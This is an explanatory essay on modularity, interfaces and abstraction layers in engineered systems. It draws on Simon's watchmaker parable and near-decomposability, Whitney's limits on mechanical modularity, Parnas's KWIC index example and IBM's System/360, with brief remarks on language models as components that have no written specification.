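# Modularity and abstraction layers: how large engineered systems stay manageable, and whether learned AI components fit

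## What modules, interfaces and layers are for

Modularity means dividing a system into parts that people can build, change and repair more or less separately. Engineers use it in cars, telephone networks and buildings, and above all in software, where a single program can have tens of millions of lines. They often combine it with abstraction layers, stacking the parts so that whoever works on one needs only a simplified picture of the one beneath. Two papers shaped much of the theory, one from 1962 by Herbert Simon, who studied organisations, and one from 1972 by the computer scientist David Parnas.

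### Loading a web page

Suppose someone types a website's address into Chrome, Google's browser, and presses enter. Chrome runs as several programs at once, called processes. Code in the main one, the browser process, works out whether the text is a search query or an address, as Kosaka explains in *Inside look at modern web browser (part 2)*. It then looks up the numerical address of the site's server. The user's computer and the server open a connection under TCP, a protocol for carrying data across a network, by exchanging three short messages, and then agree on a method of encryption. According to MDN's *Populating the page*, a guide for web developers, these two steps take two round trips between the machines, or three with an older version of the encryption protocol, before the browser can request the page.

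The server sends back a file in HTML, the language of web pages. Chrome checks the site and the data against known malicious sites, and the browser process passes the file to a separate renderer process. The renderer turns the HTML into a tree of page elements and the style rules into a second tree, then merges the two. It computes the size and position of every box and paints the result, sometimes handing part of the painting to the graphics chip. For smooth scrolling, the renderer's main thread must finish its share of each update in under 16.67 milliseconds, and a screen of 2048 by 1536 pixels has more than three million pixels to paint.

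Underneath, the operating system starts the processes, gives each its own memory and restricts what they can access. Below that are the chips, such as the M6, which Apple makes on a 2-nanometre process (Apple, 2026). In the *Jim Keller* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Keller, a chip designer, lists the levels from the bottom up: atoms, doped silicon, transistors, logic gates, then units such as adders.

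Nobody knows how every part of a large engineered system works. Programmers are often asked in job interviews what happens when you type a URL and hit enter. Surfing Complexity's *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (2026) points out that even a good answer leaves out a lot, such as the signal that fires inside the operating system when the key goes down or the modulation scheme of the Wi-Fi link. When the engineer Brendan Gregg interviewed candidates at Netflix, he kept asking deeper questions until they ran out of answers, to see whether they would admit it. The post also recalls that in 1994 Louis Bucciarelli, an engineering professor at MIT, described a sociologist's complaint that fewer than 20 percent of Americans knew how their telephone worked. Bucciarelli wondered whether the sociologist knew about call routing, echo suppression, satellite links and the finances of the phone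 companies, and came to doubt that anyone did.

Even one part of the example is too big for one person. Open Hub, a site that measures open-source projects, counts about 36.5 million lines of code in 43 languages in Chromium, the project Chrome is built on. Someone reading a line a second, eight hours every working day, would need about five years to finish, and much of the code would have changed by then. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had about 42.6 million lines by mid-2026, according to OSTechNix. Its creator, Linus Torvalds, said "Nobody knows the whole kernel anymore" in eWeek's *Torvalds Says Open Source Is the Way to Combat Software Complexity* (2018).

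### Why knowing the parts is not enough

Size would be only a minor problem if a system's behaviour were just the sum of its parts' behaviour. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) roughly defined a complex system as one with "a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way", so that the properties of the whole are hard to infer even from the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction. He added that he meant nothing mystical by this. Someone can believe that physics determines everything a browser does and still be unable, in practice, to work out how a given page will behave.

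Web pages show this on a small scale. If an author leaves out an image's dimensions, the renderer lays out the page without them. When the image arrives late over a slow connection, the renderer has to compute the layout again and repaint, as MDN describes. The layout code and the network both work as designed, but their combination creates extra work that someone who had examined each alone would have had no particular reason to expect.

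Simon noticed that scientists can treat complicated things as simple units. An astronomer may take a whole star as elementary, and a biologist a cell. Simon wrote that careful scientists "usually get away with it". Engineers who divide a system similarly assume that they can treat each part as a unit. Whether they can depends on how weakly the parts interact with one another, a property that Simon called near-decomposability.

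### The terms

A *module* is a part of a system that people can work on, replace or study with little knowledge of the other parts. Chrome's renderer is a module because a team can rewrite its layout code while the people responsible for network requests carry on as before. Modules don't always match the separate pieces of a running program. Kosaka's *Inside look at modern web browser (part 1)* describes a redesign that turns parts of Chrome's browser process into services. On a powerful computer Chrome can run them as separate processes, and on a weak one it merges them to save memory, but the programmers' division of the work can be the same either way. Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) treats a module as "a responsibility assignment" and notes that two quite different divisions could conceivably produce an identical program once assembled.

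An *interface* is everything about a module that the builders of other parts are entitled to know and rely on. Much of the interface between Chrome's browser process and its renderer consists of messages. The browser process tells the renderer to take on a new page and passes it the stream of incoming HTML. The renderer returns a confirmation and later a notice that the page has loaded, at which point the spinning icon stops. Interfaces also exist between organisations. The published standards for HTML specify what a page's author may expect of any browser. Kosaka stresses that no standard covers how a browser is built internally, and one company's design may have nothing in common with another's.

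An *abstraction* is a simplified description of a module that its users work with in place of its internals. For example, TCP lets the programmer who writes a browser's request code assume that the data that goes in at one end comes out at the other. The programmer can usually ignore how this happens. TCP cuts the data into segments, the receiving computer acknowledges those that arrive, and the sending computer resends the missing ones. The sender also limits the amount of unacknowledged data in transit to the receiver's free space or a running estimate of what the network can carry, whichever is smaller. That estimate starts low and roughly doubles with every round trip until segments begin to go missing or it reaches a set threshold. Interface and abstraction overlap, but the interface is the list of things a user may count on, while the abstraction is the picture of the module the user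 has in mind when counting on them.

A *layer* is a module that uses only the services of the layer below and offers services to the layer above. Kosaka divides a computer into three layers, with hardware at the bottom, the operating system in the middle and applications on top. OpenStax's textbook chapter *Computer Levels of Abstraction* also describes the whole machine as a series of levels, each built on the one below. Chrome gets its memory from the operating system, so its programmers need not deal with the memory chips. The word "only" makes this definition stricter than the everyday sense of "layer". Chrome's browser process and renderer are both modules, but neither is a layer beneath the other, because each uses the other's services. The browser process relies on the renderer to display the page, and when a user clicks a link, the renderer sends the browser process a request to fetch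 the next page.

A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from a written specification. Chrome's check against known malicious sites, as Kosaka describes it, is a comparison that a programmer could write as a rule. A filter trained on millions of honest and fraudulent pages could have the same job at the same point in the sequence, but no one would have written the rule it follows.

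A *language model* is a learned component that takes text and produces text, and the instruction given to it is the *prompt*. Chip makers now include hardware for running learned components, such as the "Neural Engine" that Apple's M6 has alongside its general and graphics cores. A browser can summarise the open page by giving a language model the page's text and a prompt to summarise it in three plain sentences. To the rest of the browser, the summariser looks like any other module, with text going in and text coming out. But nobody specified how the model should turn the input into the output, so there is no design document that lists what the summariser's users can rely on.

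### Three expected benefits

Parnas listed three benefits that programmers of his day expected from dividing a system into modules. Separate groups should be able to work on separate modules with little need to communicate, which shortens development. It should be possible to change one module drastically without changing the others. And it should be possible to study the system one module at a time, so that its designers understand it better and design it better. Modules do not guarantee any of these benefits, since Parnas noted that the systems most often held up as problem cases were already highly modular. The three benefits can therefore be used to judge any way of dividing a system. Each also gives a definite meaning to the idea that a system can be manageable although nobody understands the whole.

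Groups can work separately when each can finish its part knowing only that part and the interfaces around it. The Linux kernel is one of the largest tests of this. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counted 14,344 changes from 2,141 developers and at least 227 employers in a 70-day release cycle, about 205 a day. Torvalds said in 2018 that he knows the big picture of every area and can judge a change by it, but relies on maintainers for the specifics. The kernel documentation's *Linux kernel management style* makes this a rule, warning managers that the people under them "had better know the details better than you". Each part therefore needs someone who knows it well. It is less clear how much of the kernel's ability to handle so many changes comes from its modules. Torvalds (2008) wrote on the kernel's mailing list that developers keep the code "generally pretty modular"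 to make it easier to combine their work, but that he saw trust between people as the primary issue.

In a modular system, someone who changes a module can tell what else must change, and usually nothing does. Sometimes only the people on one side of an interface avoid extra work. Google brought Chrome to Macs with Arm processors in 2020 and to Windows machines with them in 2024, and the Chromium Blog announced a version for Linux on Arm for the second quarter of 2026. People who write ordinary web pages didn't have to rewrite them for the new chips, but Google's engineers did have work to do, and the company called the Linux version "a significant undertaking". In the Linux kernel, the hard changes are those that belong to no single part. According to ServerWatch's *Open Source Summit* (2017), Kees Cook, a Google developer who works on security, had to send patches to one subsystem after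 another or maintain a complete kernel himself.

Moving the boundaries between modules is harder still. Chromium's *Multi-process Architecture* recounts that around 2006, one bug in the code that draws pages could crash an entire browser and every open tab. Chrome's designers put that code into separate processes, so that a user can close one frozen tab and keep the rest. They later gave each site embedded in a page its own process, to stop one site from reading another's data. Kosaka reports that this took years because it changed how the embedded pages communicate. The engineers had to adapt the browser's developer tools, and even a search for a word on the page now had to run across several processes. Parnas's second benefit, which covers changes inside a module, helps much less when the boundaries are in the wrong place.

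Modularity lets a person understand one part of a system, or find a fault in it, by reading only that part and the interfaces of its neighbours. In a comment on the Surfing Complexity post, an engineer who worked on an early all-digital telephone switch in 1977 described a case where this failed. His team had planned neat layers of abstraction, but a century of analogue signalling practice would not fit into them. He recalled that the operating system was elegant but the signalling code was a heap of special cases. Nobody could study that code without George, a veteran the company had lent them, and programmers went to his office all day to ask what some old device would do next.

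In the same comments, Simon Wardley, one of the writers the post discusses, distinguished a part of a system that some people don't understand from one that nobody understands. An executive who never looks at code relies on a chain of people who do, and somewhere along that chain someone understands the code or can at least recover that understanding. This is normal in large systems. Wardley worries that code from language models produces parts that nobody understands.

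### The order of the work

Anyone who has to divide a system, or to judge a division that others have made, faces roughly these tasks:

1. Test whether the system will divide at all.
2. Choose where to cut. Parnas's own rule, information hiding, is to have each module conceal a decision that is likely to change.
3. Write down what each module requires and what it guarantees in return, which engineers call its contract.
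4. Arrange the modules in layers where that helps, as the designers of the internet did.
5. Find out what users have come to depend on that nobody promised them.
6. Check the division against the actual code, and against the organisation that maintains it.

Engineers worked out these steps for parts that people had specified and written. With a learned component such as a language model, they must also establish what it does and does not guarantee, then build the rest of the system on that basis. Researchers are also looking for modules inside trained networks. When AI writes the code, someone must keep the structure intact as the code grows. The last task is to judge, by Parnas's three benefits, whether dividing large systems into modules still makes them manageable.

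## Testing whether a system can be divided

A diagram can show a system as separate boxes even when its parts strongly affect one another. In his 1962 paper, Simon argued that complex systems are very often hierarchies, by which he meant that they consist of subsystems, which consist of smaller subsystems, down to some level that the observer treats as elementary. He did not mean that any part has authority over another. A book is a hierarchy in this sense, with its chapters, sections, paragraphs and sentences, and so is an animal, with its organs, tissues and cells.

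The paper argues that complicated systems form much faster when they are built from stable parts. It also argues that the parts of many such systems behave almost independently in the short run, so people can study them one at a time.

### Two watchmakers

Simon made the first argument with a parable. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, each build watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Tempus loses his shop because an unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone, and he has to start again. Hora prospers because he builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and makes a watch from ten of the larger ones. When the phone rings, he loses only the piece he is working on.

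Suppose that the chance of an interruption while either man adds a part is 0.01. Simon compared them on three quantities:

| | Tempus | Hora | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemblies to complete per watch | 1 | 111 | 1/111 |
| Parts lost per interruption | about 100 | about 5 | 20 |
| Chance of completing an assembly once started | 44 in a million | 9 in 10 | Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts |

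Multiplying the ratios gives about 3,600, and Simon estimated that Tempus would take roughly 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

This is too high by a factor of two. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for a course on computer systems at MIT, credits Nancy Lynch with pointing out the error and sets out a corrected method due to Tom Leighton. To get *k* parts together, a watchmaker must first get *k* − 1 together and then add one more without interruption. If *p* is the chance of an interruption, adding that last part takes *T* = 1/(1 − *p*) tries on average, and before each try he has to build the first *k* − 1 parts again. So the expected number of steps is

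*S*(*k*) = *T* + *T* × *S*(*k* − 1), with *S*(0) = 0,

which works out to *S*(*k*) = (1/(1 − *p*)^*k* − 1)/*p*. For Tempus, with *k* = 1,000, this comes to 2,316,257 steps. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each assembly of ten, and 111 assemblies take him 1,174 steps. Hora is therefore 1,973 times as fast.

Saltzer traces the mistake to the ratio of 20, which compares the parts each man loses per interruption. It should compare the average number of steps in each man's attempts at an assembly. Tempus almost never finishes, so his average attempt lasts about 100 steps. Hora finishes nine attempts out of ten, so his lasts about 9.6 steps, not 5. The ratio should therefore be about 10.5, which roughly halves the product.

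Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the phone interrupts the work. If the chance of an interruption falls to 0.001, the same formula gives Tempus about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,116. With no interruptions, Hora is slower, needing 1,110 steps to Tempus's 1,000, because dividing the watch adds 110 joins.

Simon applied the parable to biology. He did not take his own number seriously as an estimate there, but he concluded that the time a complex form needs to evolve depends critically on whether there are stable intermediate forms. He suggested that most of the complex systems we see are hierarchies because, among possible complex forms, "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve". He saw something similar in political history, where Alexander the Great's empire broke up after his death into some of the large subsystems from which he had assembled it.

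Simon's other example is a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. There are 100^10 combinations, so a thief who tries them blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the thief can set one dial at a time and needs about 500 attempts. Simon thought the watchmaker example probably understates the benefit of hierarchy and the safe example may overstate it, since the safe example assumes every combination is equally likely. Programmers get a similar signal when they can test a module by itself. If they can only test the finished program, a fault could lie in any part or combination of parts.

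### Near-decomposability

The second argument rests on a mathematical result from *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Simon and Ando, 1961). If a system's parts interact strongly within groups and only very weakly between them, the system behaves like a set of independent subsystems combined with one simpler system that links them.

Simon explained this with a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between the rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after several hours the cubicles within each room will be nearly the same, while the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days the whole building will be at almost one temperature.

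The arithmetic is easy for a smaller building in which rooms A and B have two cubicles each. The table shows how fast each pair of cubicles exchanges heat, in degrees per hour for each degree of temperature difference between them.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The matrix is nearly decomposable because its large numbers sit in square blocks along the diagonal and everything outside the blocks is small. The temperature of A1 changes at the rate (A2 − A1) + 0.01(B1 − A1) + 0.01(B2 − A1). Subtracting the matching expression for A2 shows that the temperature difference between the two cubicles shrinks at 2.02 per hour, so it halves about every 21 minutes. The difference between the average temperatures of the two rooms shrinks at only 0.04 per hour and takes about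 17 hours to halve.

Say the cubicles in room A start at 28 and 20 degrees and those in room B at 14 and 10. After three hours, both cubicles in A are at about 23.3 degrees and both in B at about 12.7. After three days, the rooms are at 18.3 and 17.7.

Simon summed up the theory in two propositions. In the short run, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others, and in the long run, each depends on the others "in only an aggregate way". In the example, the cubicles in A settle close to their own average of 24 degrees in the first few hours, almost regardless of B. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to track the temperature. Room A responds only to the average temperature of B. If B's cubicles had started at 22 and 2 degrees, which also average 12, A would have cooled in the same way.

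If a flimsier wall raises the exchange between the rooms from 0.01 to 0.5, differences inside a room shrink at 3 per hour and the difference between the rooms shrinks at 2. By the time the cubicles in A are within 0.4 degrees of each other, the gap between the rooms has fallen from 12 degrees to 1.6. In the well-insulated building, the gap would still have been 11.3 degrees when the cubicles got that close. Room A no longer settles to its own temperature while B remains at another, so the rooms no longer behave as units. At an exchange of 1, the wall is the same as a partition, and every difference shrinks at 4 per hour.

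Weak links between the groups are not enough, because each group also has to hold together. If the partitions insulate nearly as well as the wall, with an exchange of 0.02 inside a room and 0.01 between rooms, the rates are 0.06 and 0.04. That is the same three-to-two ratio as in the flimsy building, even though very little heat crosses the wall. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, studied the accuracy of the approximation for systems that change partly by chance. He found that it depends on the strongest coupling between groups and on properties of the groups themselves, including how strongly each resists being split further.

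### A test for designers

A program has no temperature, and Simon was careful about carrying his theories over to other fields, writing that "application would be too strong a term". But a designer can ask the same questions about a program, a machine or a company that the building answers with thermometers:

1. How strongly does each part affect each other part? In a machine the answer might be a force or a flow of heat. In a program it might be how often a change to one part has forced a change to another.
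2. Can the parts be listed in an order that puts the strong effects into blocks? The number to watch is the strongest effect outside the blocks, because a low average can conceal one link that ruins the division.
3. How quickly does a group deal with a disturbance inside it, compared with how quickly the disturbance reaches other groups? The ratio was about fifty to one in the well-insulated building and three to two in the flimsy one.
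4. Does each group need only a short summary of the others? If it needs to know about their individual parts, the boundary is probably in the wrong place.

Simon noted that how many systems count as nearly decomposable depends on how good an approximation we insist on, so the test has no universal threshold. A team that can accept a monthly joint meeting can tolerate stronger links between parts than one whose members are on different continents and release software daily.

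The web page from the previous section is an example of the last question. The layout code needs only the width and height of a photograph that takes up several million bytes. As long as those two numbers arrive in time, the layout code and the network code affect each other weakly.

Real systems often have one part that can't be separated cleanly from the rest. Simon found that the flows of materials between industries made the economy look nearly decomposable except for consumption, which has strong links to most of the other subsystems, and he adjusted his account to allow for it. Similarly, nearly every module in a program can read and write a shared database. A designer can still divide the rest of such a system, but has to be much more careful about changing the shared part.

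The test can rule out a division, but several divisions of the same system may pass it. Choosing among them takes another criterion, such as Parnas's. Researchers who look for clusters inside trained networks also compare the links within groups to the links between groups.

### Objections to Simon's argument

Simon's paper argues that complex systems evolve toward hierarchy because the others tend not to survive as they grow. Saltzer points out that it doesn't follow that a designer should start with a hierarchy, though readers often take the paper as advice to design from the top down. For example, early file systems kept all their files in one flat list until Multics, an early time-sharing operating system, added nested names. The names of computers on the network were also flat at first. Saltzer also lists drawbacks of hierarchy that he did not find in Simon's paper. A hierarchical design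 may need more components, rule out a function that someone needs, or adapt badly to new circumstances. The right hierarchy can also be very hard to find among thousands of wrong ones that look equally plausible.

These are good reasons not to fix every boundary on the first day, but weaker reasons to avoid the test. A designer can run it as easily on a rough working version as on a plan, and will have better evidence by then.

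Hierarchy can also be worth having where the watchmaker argument doesn't apply. According to Saltzer, internet names such as ginger.lcs.mit.edu are nested so that people can delegate the naming. A central body creates "edu" and hands responsibility for everything under it to someone else, who creates "mit" and does the same. At the bottom, one person can call a machine "ginger" and be confident that no other computer has the same full name, although the internet had about 450 million computers when Saltzer wrote. This has more to do with letting groups work separately, the first of Parnas's three benefits, than with surviving interruptions.

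Saltzer also gives examples of large systems that are not hierarchies, including the weather and the World Wide Web. The web seems the weaker example, because links connect pages only slightly. A page displays just as well after the page it links to has vanished, so by the test above, the web divides easily into an enormous number of sites. Simon called a structure like this, with very many subsystems at one level, a "flat" hierarchy, and gave a diamond and a gas as examples. The weather is a stronger example. Meteorologists do divide it into levels, but Saltzer thinks they do so to make their models tractable, and that the atmosphere isn't really like that. Simon can accept the weather as an exception because he only claimed that a large proportion of complex systems are hierarchies, but this also means that someone dividing a new system can't assume it is one.

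Some parts belong to several systems at once. The blog post *Complex systems* (2011) gives the example of a business lobby group, which can influence both a government's policies and a healthcare company's strategy but is contained in neither. In the matrix, such a part would have large entries in two blocks. A designer can put it in one group and accept a strong link to the other, make it a separate module that both groups use, or split it.

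A deeper worry is that observers may impose the hierarchy they find. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) criticises the claim that the world is made up of systems, because thinking in systems involves its own simplifying assumptions and modelling choices. Simon had earlier suggested that if there are important systems that are complex without being hierarchic, they may largely "escape our observation and our understanding", because working out their behaviour would take more memory and calculation than we have. He left open whether we understand the world because it is hierarchic or whether it looks hierarchic because we miss the parts that are not, though he thought the first was at least half the truth.

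This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how common hierarchies are in nature. It matters less to an engineer, who can choose a division and check whether it works. If someone grouped A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 in the example, thermometers would show within a few hours that the grouping was wrong, because A1 would be at the same temperature as A2 and more than ten degrees warmer than B1.

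Paul Cilliers, a philosopher who wrote the introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, agreed that hierarchy is essential to complex systems but thought that near-decomposability was "a little optimistic". He argued that connections cutting across the hierarchy are nonlinear, so a small cause can have a disproportionate effect that is generally difficult to predict. The heat example avoids this difficulty because it is linear. Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, showed that similar results hold for one class of nonlinear systems, in an economic model of prices, but this is not a general guarantee. Software has many connections of the kind Cilliers had in mind. One that carries almost no traffic can bring down a whole program if a single wrong value crosses it, so the designer has to estimate how much damage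 a connection could do as well as how much traffic it normally carries.

Foss (2006), in *Simon on Hierarchy*, summarises a historical critique by Philip Agre. Agre argued that Simon was reacting against general systems theory and its enthusiasm for self-organisation, and that the managerial culture of the early 1960s made the patterns he saw visible. This may well explain why Simon saw hierarchies in so many places, but it does not affect whether the result about heat is true. Joe Mahoney, commenting on Foss's post, added that Simon's hierarchies are arrangements of subsystems and that the paper does not address whether markets or bosses should coordinate them. Simon himself warned against trusting the organisation chart, remarking that a company's formal hierarchy "exists only on paper". He proposed finding the groups in a society by recording who talks to whom.

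### Chips and engines

Some systems resist division for physical reasons. Daniel Whitney, an engineer at MIT, recalled that his sponsors at the US defence research agency DARPA urged his group to "get smart" and design mechanical products the way chip makers design chips. The appeal was that chips took far less labour to develop for their number of parts. According to *Physical Limits to Modularity* (Whitney, 2002), about 300 people could bring a microprocessor with 3 million parts into production in three years. A car with about 10,000 parts took 750 to 1,500 people about four years, and an aeroplane with 3 million parts might take 5,000 people five years.

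Chip designers can work in two almost entirely separate stages. They first create and test a library of standard elements, such as logic gates, and then combine those elements into a system. Whitney argued that this works because a chip processes signals. The power in a signal is tiny and only its logical meaning matters, so a chip can treat anything from 0 to 0.5 volts as 0. The elements also draw almost no power from one another, so a gate behaves the same way in a finished processor as it did on the test bench.

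An engine has to deliver power, and its side effects, such as vibration, heat and wear, can be as powerful as its main function. A jet engine's rotor must be balanced to within about 0.01 percent or it will explode. When two mechanical parts are connected, each changes how the other behaves, an effect Whitney called back-loading. He estimated that avoiding it between a turbine and a propeller the way chips do would require a turbine as big as a house and a propeller as small as a muffin fan. Engineers therefore always test a car's transmission under load, because its behavior by itself doesn't tell them enough.

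Mechanical parts also do several jobs at once. The outer case of an automatic transmission carries loads, holds fluid, reduces noise and keeps the gears in position, among other things. A separate part for each job would make the car too heavy or too wasteful. The pins that link a disk drive to a computer are far bigger than the signal requires, so manufacturers can standardise their shape without reducing performance, but an oversized connection in an aircraft would add weight. Hölttä, Suh and de Weck (2005) similarly concluded in *Tradeoff Between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products* that the need for low weight, tight packaging and low power consumption can rule out a fully modular design.

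Whitney predicted that these products would not become more modular, except for items such as fasteners, motors and valves, which designers already buy from catalogues. He also acknowledged that real chips fall short of his ideal, because tightly packed elements can heat one another and force designers to check the whole system again. *Limits to Modularity*, a working paper that draws on interviews in 2002 and 2003 with 60 companies and 15 research institutions involved in chip design, examines such limits in the industry that Whitney used as his model. Chips and the products he discussed therefore differ in degree. The closer a design gets to its limits of space, heat or weight, the more its parts affect one another.

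By Whitney's argument, a designer should also ask whether a part behaves the same after it is connected to the others. Software should do well on this test, because a program carries no mechanical load and programmers can make its interfaces as roomy as they like. But modules that run on the same computer still share its memory and processor time. Code on the main thread of Chrome's renderer has a tight deadline for each update during smooth scrolling, and a slow function in one module uses up time that the others need. The page could stutter even if each module passed every test by itself.

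## Choosing where to divide it

When several divisions of a system pass the test, some will accommodate later changes much better than others. In his 1972 paper, Parnas compared two ways of dividing one small program.

The program makes a KWIC ("key word in context") index. It takes a list of lines, such as book titles, and makes every *circular shift* of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. It then prints all the shifts in alphabetical order, so a reader can look up a title under any of its words. From the titles "clocks and watches" and "old maps" it would print "and watches clocks", "clocks and watches", "maps old", "old maps" and "watches clocks and". Parnas thought a good programmer could write it in a week or two, so it is manageable without modules. He treated it as a large project because a real large project would have been impractical to cover thoroughly.

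### One program, two divisions

Small experiments had suggested to Parnas that most programmers would follow the steps of the processing, as if they were drawing a flowchart:

1. *Input* reads the lines and stores them in memory, packing four characters into each memory word. It marks the end of every word of text with a special character and records where each line starts.
2. *Circular Shift* makes a table with one entry for each shift, giving the number of the original line and the position where the shift begins.
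3. *Alphabetizing* makes a second table with the same entries in alphabetical order.
4. *Output* uses the sorted table and the stored lines to print the index.
5. *Master Control* runs the other four in turn.

With the two example titles, Circular Shift would produce the entries (1, 0), (1, 7), (1, 11), (2, 19) and (2, 23), if we count one position for each character and each end marker. Alphabetizing would put (1, 7) first, because "and" begins at position 7. Anyone who writes the Alphabetizing or Output module has to know what these pairs mean and how Input packed the characters.

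Parnas's other division has six modules:

1. *Line Storage* holds the lines and provides functions for using them. For example, CHAR(1, 3, 2) gives the second character of the third word of line 1, which is the "a" in "watches".
2. *Input* reads the lines and calls Line Storage to store them.
3. *Circular Shifter* provides similar functions for the shifts, as if it held a full list of them. CSCHAR(2, 1, 1) gives the first character of the second shift. Other modules cannot tell whether Circular Shifter has stored the shifts or works out each character on demand.
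4. *Alphabetizer* provides a function called ITH. ITH(1) gives the number of the shift that comes first alphabetically, which in the example is 2.
5. *Output* prints the index by calling these functions.
6. *Master Control* does much the same job as before.

Parnas then listed five decisions that someone might well want to change, and checked which modules each change would affect.

| Decision that may change | Modules affected in the flowchart division | Modules affected in the other division |
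|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in main memory | Every module | Line Storage |
| Packing four characters into each memory word | Every module | Line Storage |
| Making a table of shifts instead of storing them in full | Circular Shift, Alphabetizing, Output | Circular Shifter |
| Sorting the whole list once, before printing | Alphabetizing, Output | Alphabetizer |

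If "every module" means all five, these changes would require 16 revisions to modules in the flowchart division and 5 in the other.

The flowchart division also makes it harder for groups to work separately. They first have to agree on the layout of the tables, which affects the efficiency of every module, and Parnas expected this joint work to be a major part of the project. In the other division they only need to agree on the names of the functions and the number and types of values each one takes, so they can start separate work much earlier. To understand Output in the flowchart division, a reader must also learn something about Input, Circular Shift and Alphabetizing, because parts of the tables make sense only to someone who knows how those modules work. Parnas thought the other division avoided this, but he called that his "subjective judgment".

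The table makes the comparison look more decisive than it is. Parnas wrote both the list of changes and the division that handles them, and he had already assigned every decision on the list to a module. The only practical use of that division he mentioned was in undergraduate class projects. Suppose a librarian wants the index to show a page number beside each title. In Parnas's division, Input, Line Storage and Output would all have to change to read, store and print the number. In the flowchart division, the change might affect only Input and Output. How well Parnas's division works depends on how well its designer predicted what would change.

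### Hiding the decisions likely to change

Parnas advised designers to start with a list of decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to design each module to hide one of them from the others. This rule is called information hiding. He concluded that beginning with a flowchart is almost always a mistake. Cunningham, in *Revealing the Secrets of David Parnas*, explains that the hidden decision is the module's "secret", and complains that programmers often reduce the idea to hiding data. The secret can also be an algorithm, the hardware a module uses or a requirement that customers may revise. Several modules can safely rely on a decision that is unlikely to change.

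Processing order is a poor guide because most decisions matter at more than one step. Every step of the index program uses the stored lines, so no step can hide how the program stores them. The order of the steps can also change, since the program might sort all the shifts before printing anything or find each one as needed. Parnas therefore recommended keeping the order of processing inside a single module as far as practical. He gave the same advice about alphabetical order, which programmers might easily treat as fixed, although Swedish dictionaries put "ä" after "z" and German ones usually put it with "a".

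Parnas's second example, which the 1971 version of his paper describes in more detail, was a translator for a simple programming language whose programs consist of rules for replacing one piece of text with another. Programmers can build such a translator as an interpreter, which applies each rule as it comes to it, or as a compiler, which first turns the rules into machine code. The conventional modules for an interpreter are quite different from those for a compiler. Parnas instead had one module store the rules, one apply them, one handle the text and one choose the next rule, along with modules for input and output. This division worked for both, and switching between them mainly meant changing the module that applied the rules.

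A designer can hide the right decision and still reveal too much in the interface. Parnas also found this mistake in his own index program. His specification for Circular Shifter gave the shifts in a fixed order, with all the shifts of line 1 before those of line 2, though no other module needed this. He needed to promise only that every shift would appear exactly once and that a caller could find out which line it came from. The promised order prevented a later programmer from writing a Circular Shifter that produced the shifts already in alphabetical order, which would have left Alphabetizer with nothing to do.

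### Speed and hierarchy

Information hiding can make a program slower. To compare two shifts, Alphabetizer calls Circular Shifter for every character, and Circular Shifter may then call Line Storage. Modules in the flowchart division read the stored tables directly and transfer control to one another only a few times. Parnas proposed that programmers write calls between modules and that a tool copy the called code into place before the program runs. Compilers now do much of this automatically, while programmers still edit the modules separately. Compilers can't copy the code into place when the modules run on different computers, where each call may take thousands of times longer than a call inside one program.

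Parnas also distinguished a good division from a hierarchy, a term he used more narrowly than Simon did. He meant that some modules use others and no chain of uses leads back to where it started. In his index program, Circular Shifter uses Line Storage, and Alphabetizer and Output use Circular Shifter. This makes the upper modules simpler, and it lets someone remove them and build something else on what remains. For example, Line Storage could become the basis of a program that answers questions about the text. Parnas concluded that a hierarchy and a good division are both desirable but independent. A program could have a hierarchy and still expose its storage format to every module, and a program whose modules hide their decisions well might have no hierarchy.

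### Design rules and the System/360

People can work on modules separately only if they agree on the decisions that remain visible. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark called these decisions *design rules* in their 2000 book of that name. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) distinguishes hidden modules, whose design decisions do not affect other modules, from visible ones, which contain rules that the designers of hidden modules must obey. In Parnas's index program, the names and parameters of functions such as CHAR are design rules. The flowchart division has design rules too, but they include the packing of the characters and the layout of the tables, the very decisions someone may want to change.

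The book's main example is the System/360, a family of computers that IBM announced in 1964. Baldwin and Clark write that the industry had been designing each new computer system "from the ground up". Only new systems could use new technology, and supporting older programs was becoming "a problem of nightmarish proportions" (quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry*, 2000).

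IBM's designers chose one set of instructions that every processor in the family had to carry out, so a customer could move to a faster machine and keep the same programs. They also standardised the connections between processors and devices such as disk drives. Within those rules, engineers could design the inside of each processor and device as they liked.

The rules also let in competitors, which began selling devices that plugged into IBM's computers without asking its permission. IBM claimed that it owned the interfaces, but they were too simple to patent, so it could only sue after the devices were on the market. The courts eventually ruled mostly in IBM's favour, but by then the firms were well established and IBM's customers expected open interfaces. Twelve new branches of the computer industry appeared between 1965 and 1975. More than 200 firms had entered by 1980, and about 80 percent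 of them made modules, not whole systems. We can't tell from a single industry how much of this growth came from the modular design, because electronics were also getting much cheaper. But the case does show that a firm that publishes good design rules may lose control over who uses them.

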